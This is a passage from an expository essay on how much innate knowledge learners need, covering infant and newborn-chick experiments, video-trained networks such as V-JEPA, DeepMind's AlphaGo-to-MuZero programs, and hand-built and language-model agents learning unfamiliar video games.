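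*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) points out that an infant may look longer at something out of surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that most tasks can't distinguish these. It describes a decade of work by ManyBabies, a collaboration that repeats infant studies in many laboratories at once. In its first project, 67 laboratories confirmed that infants prefer the melodic speech adults use with babies. Several later projects found no effect, or the opposite of the predicted one. In one, 37 laboratories tested whether infants prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them, as earlier studies had reported, and the results did not support this.

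*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* has since reported the preference again, measuring where infants looked instead of which character they reached for. The new measure or a different scene with a larger effect may explain the success. But if the finding depends on such choices, it is weak evidence for a system that is supposed to work automatically from birth.

These replications concerned speech, social judgement and the learning of abstract rules, so they don't directly undermine the findings about objects, which come from many laboratories, though mostly from small studies. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) showed nine- and ten-month-olds four kinds of impossible event, involving actions, number, solidity and whether objects hold together. The infants' pupil sizes showed no clear sign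 of a general surprise response, but with only 21 infants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Even if infants expect objects to behave in these ways, they may have learned to. At ten waking hours a day, a four-month-old has had about 1,200 hours of experience. Studies of newborns are more informative. Spelke cites one in which newborns perceived a partly hidden moving rod as whole, but only if it moved in rapid jumps, like the frames of a film. In another, newborns who heard a series of syllables looked longer at a picture with the same number of items when the choice was between 4 and 12, but could not tell 4 from 8.

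### Animals raised in controlled surroundings

Researchers can't prevent human babies from seeing objects, but they can control what an animal sees from birth. In the 1950s and 1960s Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk placed animals on a platform between a shallow drop and what looked like a deep one. A sheet of glass made both sides safe. Rats raised in darkness avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised in darkness at first walked onto both sides, but came to avoid the deep one as their vision improved over a few days. The cats can't have learned this from falling, because the deep side had always been safe for them.

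Chicks suit such experiments especially well. They can walk on their first day and need no parents, as *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out. They also become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay close to it, so researchers can hide the object and watch where a chick goes.

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched eight chicks in darkness and kept each one for four days in a chamber whose walls displayed a virtual room. The room contained one moving object and nothing that could hide it. On the following days, two virtual screens rose from the floor. In some trials the object went behind one of them, and all eight chicks spent more time near that screen in the first minute. In harder trials a screen moved in front of the object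 and then aside, with the object still behind it. Seven of the eight chose correctly in these trials too.

In a second experiment, four chicks saw an object that always came out from behind the screen it had entered. Another four saw an object that always came out from behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. The two patterns were equally predictable, and each chick saw its pattern thousands of times. In tests where the object stayed hidden, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen it had gone behind. The chicks that had seen the object teleport had not learned to expect it behind the other screen.

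Each experiment used only eight chicks, but in the first, each chick completed more than 700 trials and nearly all the chicks showed the effect individually, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A simpler explanation, that chicks go wherever they last saw the object without any expectation about hidden things, would account for the teleporting experiment but not for the trials with the moving screen. In those trials, the object disappeared in the middle of the room and the chicks looked for it at the side.

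Experience still matters. Wood and colleagues report that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place are later worse at finding hidden objects. To develop this skill, chicks seem to need to see objects move smoothly, but not to see them pass behind other things. Raising an animal without one kind of experience can show that it doesn't need that kind, but not that it needs no experience.

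The expectation may also be learned before hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina long before the eyes open, and each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object would. Developing brains strengthen connections between nerve cells that fire in close succession. In simulations, these two processes together gave networks useful expectations for visual tasks. If this happens in chicks, they know about objects at hatching, but this knowledge isn't innate in the strict sense, because the brain would have learned it from signals it produced itself. Spelke suggests that similar activity may prepare human infants for their first encounters with objects.

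People can set such principles aside quickly, at least on a screen. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, Liu and Xu (2025) showed adults and children aged four to six either four or six animated events that broke a physical rule. In some, a ball seemed to roll through a solid wall. In others, an object lowered behind one screen turned up behind a different one. Afterwards both age groups tended to predict that new objects would break the same rule, though less often when the new event differed more from the ones they had seen. Some participants explained the events without giving up the rule, for instance by suggesting there was a hole in the wall.

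It is not clear why a handful of examples changed people's predictions when thousands had not changed the chicks' behaviour. The experiments differed in species, age and kind of test, and people know that a film or a game can show impossible things. That knowledge helps in games, where a figure may leave one edge of the screen and reappear at the other. A player can accept this as a rule of the game and still expect real objects to behave normally.

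### Expectations learned from video

The chick experiments suggest that an animal can expect hidden objects to persist without ever having watched one pass out of view. They leave open whether a learner could get the same expectation from watching the world. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested this with V-JEPA, a neural network developed at Meta. V-JEPA is not told what an object is. During training, it receives ordinary videos with parts blanked out and has to predict its own internal summary of the missing parts, not their exact pixels.

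The researchers then adapted the infant method, using pairs of short videos that matched except that one contained something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The network predicted how each video would continue, and its answer counted as correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. Guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA scored 98%, 66% and 62% on three collections of videos. Untrained copies of the network scored close to 50%, so V-JEPA's expectations must have come from training. A network trained to predict pixels did little better than the untrained ones.

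Even a version trained on 128 hours of unique video, less than two weeks of an infant's waking life, scored above 70% on every kind of event in the easiest collection. But training repeated those videos about 2,000 times, for a total equivalent to 30 years of video. For each kind of event, Garrido and colleagues also chose the length of preceding video that gave the best score, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would with one fixed length. The network did not do reliably better than an untrained one on events that involve solidity or collisions.

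Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. Later tests showed that this understanding was limited. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, a harder test with more realistic scenes and moving cameras. A larger version trained on more than a million hours scored 52%, and people scored 96%. Su and colleagues note that 472 hours is far less than a child sees, and that the videos leave out what children feel and do.

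A network can also get the right answer for the wrong reason, because a large prediction error over a whole video, like an infant's longer look, doesn't show what caused it. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible event becomes visible, and compared the prediction error there with the usual average over the whole video. The network trained on the three children's videos scored about 80% by the usual measure on one set of events, which tested whether objects move along continuous paths, but only 54% when they counted just the error at the violation. A larger network's score on the same events rose from about 68% to 73% under the stricter measure, so not every success is for the wrong reason.

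More recent work got better results from children's videos by changing how the network learns. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network to fill in a video frame, given a tenth of it and the whole of an earlier frame. The network had to take the appearance of things from the complete frame and their movement from the few visible patches of the later one. After 868 hours of video from 34 children, it was nearly perfect on most parts of a test in which a hand moves one or two objects. For example, it predicted that an object moves as a whole and that moving a support moves whatever stands on it. Training on 132 hours from a single child gave similar results.

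A V-JEPA network trained on the same children's videos did much worse on this test, so the learner's design mattered as well as its experience. Aw and colleagues distinguish innate machinery, such as a network's structure and way of learning, from innate content, such as a concept of an object. Their network has a good deal of innate machinery, including short hand-written procedures that turn its predictions into answers, but it has to learn its content. They call this position "architectural nativism" and present it as a challenge to the view that infants are born with extensive knowledge of objects.

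The challenge succeeds against one argument for that view, that infants know too much too early to have learned it. A network can learn some of the same things from a few hundred hours of video, though Aw and colleagues' test did not include hidden objects. But this doesn't show that babies learn them that way. The chicks had never seen one thing pass behind another, so ordinary learning from such events can't explain their behaviour. Infants may have a similar head start, which learning then extends. Marcus goes further and lists a way of representing individuals that persist over time among the things that may need to be innate.

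None of the video experiments trained a network only on what the chicks had seen. The chicks had spent four days with a single object that was never hidden. If a network trained only on that experience passed the hiding tests, its expectation that hidden objects reappear would have to come from its design or from a generalisation about smooth movement.

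## Programs that learned board games and Atari from scratch

Researchers can also test what a learner must start with by removing knowledge from a program and measuring how well it then plays. Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind did this with AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, each of which started with less human knowledge than the one before. The company had a practical motive, because human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable" for some problems, as Silver and Hassabis wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017).

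### AlphaGo began with human games

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) narrowed the search with a policy network, which gave each move a probability, and a value network, which estimated who would win.

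AlphaGo's policy network first trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human expert's next move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human moves. The value network learned to judge positions from another 30 million, each taken from a different self-play game. Training it on complete human games had failed because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions.

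During play, AlphaGo combined both networks with tree search, which explores possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol five months later.

### One cycle of self-play with tree search

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a single network with random settings. It took in the stones on the board and gave move probabilities and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

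Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, always choosing the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, P is the probability the network gave it, n is how many simulations have tried it, N is how many have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into Q for every move on the way there.

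Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. The network gave move A a probability of 0.50, and 60 simulations have tried it, with an average value of 0.10. It gave move B a probability of only 0.10, and 9 simulations have tried it, with an average value of 0.40. A's score is 0.10 + 0.50 × 10/61 ≈ 0.18, and B's is 0.40 + 0.10 × 10/10 = 0.50. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though the network gave A a higher probability.

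If B keeps doing well, the 1,600 simulations might end with 1,100 on B, 400 on A and 100 on other moves. The program picks its move according to these shares, and both sides play this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's shares, so B's rises from 10% towards 69%. It also moves the network's value for the position towards the result of the game. If that value was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, which counts as 1, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training reduces it.

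After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The best network then produced the next 25,000 games for training.

A random network has no idea which moves are good, so the first real information comes from finished games, which the rules can score. Once the network can judge positions near the end, the search can use those judgements to assess earlier positions. The search remained essential even after training. By the researchers' Elo estimates, the final program had a rating of 5,185, but its network playing without any search had only 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. (These ratings come from games between programs, so they aren't comparable with human chess ratings.)

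### Why the program ended up stronger without human games

After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Some of that margin came from a better network rather than from dropping human games. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more.

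For a fairer test, they trained an identical network to predict the moves in human games. This network played better than the self-taught program at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. The network trained on human games was always more accurate at predicting professionals' moves.

The two networks had different targets. A network trained by imitation learns to play what a strong person would play, mistakes included, so even perfect imitation would only bring it to the level of the people it copies. In self-play, the target is the move that the search selects, which is usually better than the one the network would choose without it. As the network improves, so does the search, which raises the target.

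This explains why imitation alone falls short, but not why a program that starts with human games and continues with self-play should end up weaker. The closest test is AlphaGo Master, which used the same type of network and the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but lost 89–11 to a second AlphaGo Zero that had a larger network and had trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Master also used hand-made descriptions of Go positions and, like the original AlphaGo, finished simulated games with quick, rough moves, so human games may not account for the whole difference.

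Training on human games could have limited a program by keeping its self-play close to human habits. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

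Human games helped the original AlphaGo, whose search worked better with a policy network trained to imitate human moves than with a stronger one trained by self-play. Its developers supposed this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while self-play had settled on a single best one. AlphaGo Zero may have avoided this problem because its network learned from search results that gave weight to several moves.

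### AlphaZero and MuZero removed more

Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change how good the position is for either player, so each position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero used this to learn more from its training games. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forwards. DeepMind wanted one program for several games, so AlphaZero did not use the symmetry even in Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

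Built-in knowledge and experience can partly replace each other. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes an early run in which AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go, more than four times as many as the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board. The programs also differed in other ways, including the number of simulations per move, so the extra games cannot be attributed to the symmetries alone.

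AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It scored 574.5 points out of 1,000, a lead of about 52 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish examined 60 million. A human grandmaster considers only hundreds of moves per decision, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) in *AlphaZero*. AlphaZero made up for searching less by concentrating on promising moves, as de Groot's masters did.

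AlphaZero's developers still gave it the rules, a grid matching the board, a limit on the length of games and the typical number of legal moves, which they used to set how much it experimented. Its output format was also designed for chess. For each square, 73 options covered every direction and distance a queen can move, the knight's eight jumps, and pawn promotions to a knight, bishop or rook, making 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 possible moves. When Silver and colleagues replaced this format with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

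MuZero didn't need the rules for most of what AlphaZero used them for. AlphaZero's search relied on them to work out the position after each imagined move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero replaced all three uses with a learned model (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). One part of the model turns the board into a set of internal numbers, another predicts how a move would change them, and a third uses them to predict good moves and the likely winner. Training makes these predictions accurate up to five imagined moves ahead, but the internal numbers don't have to describe a board.

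MuZero learned to play without being given the rules. It received a list of legal moves at each turn and the result at the end of the game. It had no such list when it searched ahead, but it quickly learned not to consider moves that never occurred in real games. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
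| Human games | 160,000 | None | None | None |
| Hand-made descriptions of positions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the legal moves in the real position and the result |
| Board symmetries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Convolutional network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What it learned | To imitate experts, then to choose moves and judge positions | To choose moves and judge positions | To choose moves and judge positions | The same, plus how moves change the game |
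| Amount of training | 100 million or more self-play games | 4.9 million games, or 29 million in the longer run | Chess 44 million games, shogi 24 million, Go 21 million in the early run | 1 million training steps per board game |
| Training time | Several months | 3 days, or 40 in the longer run | Chess 9 hours, shogi 12 hours, Go 13 days in the final run | 12 hours per Atari game |
| Main results | 5–0 against Fan Hui, 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 100–0 against AlphaGo, 89–11 against Master | Beat Stockfish, won 91% against the shogi champion program Elmo | Equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly better at Go |

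The short training times reflect enormous computing power, since AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors just to play its training games.

Each of the four programs used a convolutional network, tree search, or both. A convolutional network treats every part of the board alike, so it can recognize a shape in one corner after learning it in another. This suits Go, whose rules are the same across the board, better than chess, where a pawn's options depend on its row. Convolutional networks still worked for chess, so a program's built-in structure does not have to fit a game closely. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

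DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning tabula rasa, or from a blank slate. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) disputes this because the programs could not learn the rules or the idea of tree search, as people can. Gary Marcus has made a similar argument about tree search. MuZero later removed much of the objection about rules, but its designers still supplied the search.

### Atari games without rules or search

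In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the late 1970s and 1980s by reinforcement learning from the screen and the score. It used a convolutional network, was not given the rules and did not search ahead. It had to be trained separately on each game, because what it learned in one did not carry over to the next.

Researchers compare Atari programs with human testers who practised each game for about two hours. Because games award points on different scales, they convert each result to

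(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

where the random score comes from pressing buttons at random. In Boxing, random play scores about 0, the testers scored 12 and MuZero scored 100, so MuZero's result is about 830% of the human level. The table gives the median over 57 games, because a few games with huge scores would distort an average. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 200 million frames correspond to 200,000,000 / 60 ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days of continuous play.

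| Player | Uses search | Frames per game | Equivalent playing time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | – | – | About 2 hours | 100% |
| Rainbow | No | 200 million | 39 days | 231% |
| R2D2 | No | 37.5 billion | 20 years | 1,921% |
| MuZero | Yes | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 2,041% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | Yes | 200 million | 39 days | 731% |

Programs without search can far outscore the testers, but Rainbow needed about 460 times as much play as the testers had, and R2D2 about 87,000 times as much. The testers are also a modest standard. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a program called LBC that averaged more than 11,000% of the testers' level, but 77% on a measure that sets human world records at 100% and limits the influence of extreme scores.

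Even after years of play, MuZero scored below the testers in six of the 57 games. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where they averaged 4,753 points. In that game a player must make a long series of correct moves, such as climbing down to fetch a key, before scoring anything. A person can guess that the key matters, as in the redrawn game that Dubey and colleagues studied, but a program that learns only from points gets no sign that its moves are right until it scores. R2D2, a program of the same kind, did score 2,061 there.

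### Learning more from less play

MuZero Reanalyze trained on 1% as many frames as MuZero and still scored more than seven times the human testers' level. It searches positions from old games again with its improved network and trains on the new results. It also used each stored position about 20 times as often in training. People learn in a similar way when they review old games with a better understanding.

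Researchers now often use a stricter test with 26 games. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), a program may play each game for only 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours, about as long as the testers had. In 2019, a program called SimPLe scored 7.8 in Boxing within this limit, below the testers' 12.1. DreamerV3 has since scored 82, according to the comparison in *NASDAQ* (2026).

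Progress in other games has been much slower. In Alien, SimPLe scored 617 and the best program in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) scored 1,205, while the testers scored 7,128. On the scale above, the programs' scores rose from 6% to 14% of the human level. In Breakout, SimPLe scored 16 and the programs in the *NASDAQ* comparison scored between 10 and 18, while the testers scored 30. Many researchers still allow much more play, such as the 200 million frames per game used in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

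Even with equal playing time, the testers had more experience than the programs, because they came with decades of knowledge about falling, enemies and ladders, while the programs started with none. Programs that bring such knowledge to a new game, including language models, need a different comparison.

### Millions of games against a lifetime

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games of Go in his life. The figure is plausible, since someone who played five games a day for 27 years would reach 5 × 365 × 27 = 49,275. Dividing each program's self-play games by 50,000 gives the number of such lifetimes:

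- AlphaGo: 100 million / 50,000 = 2,000 lifetimes
- AlphaGo Zero, three-day run: 4.9 million / 50,000 = 98 lifetimes
- AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run: 29 million / 50,000 = 580 lifetimes

If a person spent an hour on each game, 29 million games would take about 3,300 years without a break.

The total number of games a program played in training overstates how many it needed to reach Lee's level. After 36 hours, halfway through its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten him. If it played at a steady rate, that took about 2.5 million games, or 49 lifetimes of play. But it learned very slowly at first. After three hours, or about 204,000 games, it was still greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. By then it had played four times as many games as Lee had in his career, whereas a person needs only a few games to beat someone who has just learned the rules.

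The number of games played also leaves out the program's search. At 1,600 simulations per move, a game of about 150 moves takes some 240,000 simulations, far more lines of play than a person could imagine in one game.

The comparison is also unfair to the programs because Lee learned from teachers and books that condensed millions of games played over many centuries, while AlphaGo Zero had to discover everything from its own games. A fairer comparison would set its 29 million games against the experience of the whole Go community, but nobody knows how many games that community has played. DeepMind was also not trying to keep the number of games low, and a program designed to do so might have needed far fewer.

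Programs have reached better-than-human skill at Go, chess and shogi without human examples, so human examples aren't necessary for it. Prior knowledge is still useful to people, who have much more to gain from a good start because they can't play millions of games. The results also don't show that a learner can begin with nothing, because people chose every program's network structure and learning method, and the programs that reached this level in board games also had tree search.

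The programs could gather so much experience because these games have fixed rules and clear results, and a computer can easily start a new game. A person facing an unfamiliar game has only a few attempts to learn it, so prior knowledge matters far more.

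## AI systems that meet unfamiliar games with prior knowledge

Programmers can prepare a machine for unfamiliar games by writing knowledge into it or by pretraining it on human data. For years researchers mostly tested these two approaches on different games, but in 2026 a hand-built program, several pretrained models and a group of people all played the same games.

### EMPA: a search through possible rules

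*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent, which starts with a vocabulary for describing simple video games. The vocabulary comes from a language in which people write such games. A description lists the kinds of object in a game and whether each one stays still, flies in a straight line, wanders at random, or chases or avoids something. It also gives the result when two kinds of object touch, from a list of 14 that includes destroying, picking up and teleporting. Finally, it states the conditions for winning and losing, such as that no green blocks remain. With ten kinds of object, the vocabulary can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games, and EMPA has to find out which one it is playing.

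The system learns a game's rules by Bayesian inference. It starts with all sets of rules equally probable, then raises the probability of those that predicted what just happened and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose a block moves one square to the right on four turns in a row. The rule "flies right" gave each move a probability of 1. The rule "wanders at random" gave each move a probability of only 1/5, because the block could have gone in any of four directions or stayed put. Flying right is now 5⁴ = 625 times as probable as wandering.

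EMPA also uses the vocabulary to choose what to try. It learns most from contacts between kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, so it plans routes to cause them, even long routes that earn no points. It plans by simulating the game under the most probable rules, and it rewards itself for reaching subgoals and for getting closer to them. It therefore doesn't have to wait for the game to award points, a requirement that made MuZero fail at Montezuma's Revenge.

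Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Twenty people played each game, knowing only which keys they could use, and every object was a plain block in a randomly assigned colour. The researchers measured efficiency by multiplying the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step. For example, winning all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 5/5 × 5/1,000 = 0.005, and winning only two scores 2/5 × 2/1,000 = 0.0008. EMPA did better than people on about two-thirds of the games, and its efficiency was between a tenth and ten times theirs on 79 of the 90. DDQN, an improved version of the Atari program DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less on 22.

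EMPA needed planned exploration as well as its vocabulary. When the researchers replaced that exploration with random moves, EMPA failed to win many games, about as often as DDQN did.

EMPA had two large advantages, however. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret images. The games were also written in the same language as its guesses, so the true rules were nearly always among the candidates. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the method would work as well in worlds that fit its vocabulary less closely, and whether a machine could learn such prior knowledge from experience.

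### AXIOM: a world made of objects

*AXIOM* (2025), by researchers at the company VERSES, describes a program that works from the raw picture and starts with less specific knowledge. The program is built on the assumption that the screen shows a limited number of objects, each with a position, a colour and a size. The objects are also assumed to move in simple ways, and what happens to one is assumed to depend partly on its nearest neighbour. The program has no built-in concept of picking up a key or being eaten.

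On every frame, AXIOM assigns each pixel to the object that best matches its colour and position. It sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so whatever it learns about one enemy applies to all that look the same. It describes movement with a set of patterns, such as falling or bouncing, each a simple formula for an object's next state. It learns when an object switches patterns and when the player scores points, using the object's type, the player's action and the distance to the nearest other object.

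AXIOM adds a new pattern to its model when something happens that fits none of the stored patterns well enough. Every 500 frames, it tries merging similar patterns in the part of the model that links events to points, and keeps the mergers that improve the model. For example, if it has lost points by missing a ball at several places along the bottom of the screen, it can merge those events into one rule that covers the whole edge. In a game called Gold, AXIOM scored 190 with these mergers and 45 without them.

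The researchers tested AXIOM on ten simple games of their own design, with 10,000 steps per game. It scored far higher than two leading reinforcement learning programs, BBF and DreamerV3, in four of the games. In Hunt, for example, it scored 206 against their 4 and 6. The researchers report that AXIOM matched or beat both programs in every game, but their listed averages put it behind both in two. When they told AXIOM how close two objects must be to affect each other, instead of having it learn this, its score in one of those two games, Cross, rose from −68 to −18. But the right distance varied by game, so a person had to find it each time.

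Hand-built knowledge generally reduces the experience a system needs only in games it fits. People also have to supply that knowledge, which the researchers list as AXIOM's main limitation.

### Reasoning models and people on the same games

Large language models get their prior knowledge from pretraining instead. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps with unfamiliar games. It used records of 32 people who had learned games from EMPA's family while in a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds for each level. Five of the games were the same for everyone and the sixth depended on the group, so only seven games are distinct, although the researchers count twelve, six for each group.

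Eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, played the same games. Five were versions of Qwen 3.5 and three came from DeepSeek. At each step, a model received the colour and position of every object as text and replied with a move. The text left out names such as "key" and "goal" because the people had also seen only coloured squares. The models had no training on the games, and their only record of a game was the conversation, which contained everything they had seen, done and reasoned so far. However, the instructions described such games in general terms and gave hints about discovering the rules.

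The researchers compared learning speed by counting the steps each player took to win a level for the first time. They then measured the distance between a program's distribution of counts and the human one on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means identical. Suppose people need 50, 80 and 120 steps for three levels and a program needs 100, 160 and 240. The program's counts are all twice as high, so the distance is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 using natural logarithms.

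| Player | Where its prior knowledge came from | Distance from human learning speed | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A lifetime of experience | 0 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Pretraining | 0.28 | At most 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Pretraining | Below 0.49 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Pretraining | 0.65 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Pretraining | Below 0.49 | 11% |
| EMPA | Hand-built vocabulary of rules | 0.49 | 64% |
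| DDQN | Almost none | 3.07 | 28% |

A distance of 0.28 means that the number of steps typically differed by a factor of about 1.3 (e^0.28). EMPA's distance of 0.49 corresponds to a factor of about 1.6, and DDQN's 3.07 to a factor of about 22. EfficientZero, a reinforcement learning program that learns a model of the game and searches ahead as MuZero does, had a distance of 3.22. That figure includes its practice on three easier levels that the researchers had added to each game.

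The distance can be misleading because it covers only the levels a player won and treats being faster than people the same as being slower. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, solved 11% of the levels but still came closer to the human spread than EMPA, which solved 64%. DeepSeek V4-Pro had the smallest distance, but V3.2 solved the most levels.

The share of levels solved is hard to compare between people and models. People moved on after 60 seconds whether they had won or not, so they got to try every level. A model had to win a level twice in a row to move on, so one that got stuck missed all the later levels. V3.2 solved 87% of the levels it reached, on average across the games. But those were mostly the earlier levels, and the game paused until the model moved, while people played against the clock. The results show that the best reasoning models were roughly as good as people at these games,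 but they can't show which was better.

Pretraining would not have been enough without reasoning. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the share of levels completed fell from 65% to 18% for V3.2 and from 55% to 19% for the largest Qwen model. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, V3.2's written reasoning began with working out which coloured object it controlled. It moved up, saw that the dark blue object had also moved up, and correctly concluded that it controlled that object. Later it died after touching a gold object, and its written reasoning included the idea that gold might have meant treasure. Even a colour name can carry prior knowledge from human text, which in this case was misleading.

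The models were worse than people at using what they had learned. After first winning a level, people needed a median of 32 steps for each further win and EMPA needed 34, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Often a model repeated its first winning route even when it had already described a shorter one in its reasoning. This tendency was weaker in the larger Qwen models and essentially absent in the DeepSeek models, so it seems to be a weakness of less capable models rather than a general consequence of learning from human text.

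Botos and colleagues also fed the models the same game states that the players had seen and used the models' internal activity to predict the players' brain scanner signals. In visual areas, the predicted and actual signals correlated at 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest models, compared with less than 0.015 for the best reinforcement learning program. Copies of three Qwen models with random weights did 6.4 to 6.9 times worse than the trained ones, so the match comes from training rather than from the network's design. The correlations are small, and they reflect how a model represents the current state of the game, not how it learns or plans.

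The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't control what the models' training data contained. Full descriptions of the games are publicly available, so a model may have read the rules. A game's structure can also be familiar even when the names are hidden, and anyone who knows that games often require fetching one thing and taking it to another has a good first guess. People have that knowledge too, so the comparison with them is fair, but it doesn't show how much the models' success depended on it.

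### Advice from earlier players

People rarely learn a game entirely alone, and advice from other players is also a kind of prior knowledge. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, measured its effect on 120 people, who each played five of ten games from the same family. A third learned only by playing, a third also read advice from an earlier human player, and a third also read advice written by a program. Human advice cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25.

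The program extends EMPA's method so that it can use advice. It scores each possible set of rules by

probability of the rules ∝ (how simple they are) × (how well they predict what happened) × (how likely someone who believed them would be to write this advice)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor comes from a pretrained language model, Llama 3.1. Suppose Llama gives the sentence "avoid yellow at all cost" a probability of 0.002 if yellow objects kill the player and 0.00001 if they are harmless. The advice alone then makes the deadly version 200 times as probable, before the program has touched anything yellow. With human advice, the program's median number of attempts fell from 2.5 to 1.25.

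Bad advice did harm, however. One person and one run of the program received a false warning that the green blocks in a game were dangerous. Both avoided the blocks for the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average. Advice also helped people little in games that depend on quick reactions, where only practice helps. In a further test, ten copies of the program played one after another, each using two lives and passing on written advice to the next. Performance rose over the generations in eight of the ten games, with occasional setbacks in two of those eight. The first copy had already mastered the other two games.

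The program worked well because it combined hand-built and learned knowledge. Llama 3.1 on its own never won more than one level of any game, and in seven of the ten games it often won none. But it is an older model that was not trained in reasoning. Later results from Botos and colleagues show that newer models can play such games without a hand-built vocabulary.

### Learning from one game to the next

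A good start doesn't guarantee further improvement. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied this with 32 people who played a total of 709 games of Four in a Row, small-board Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat. Each game has a tempting but often poor kind of move. In Othello, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later.

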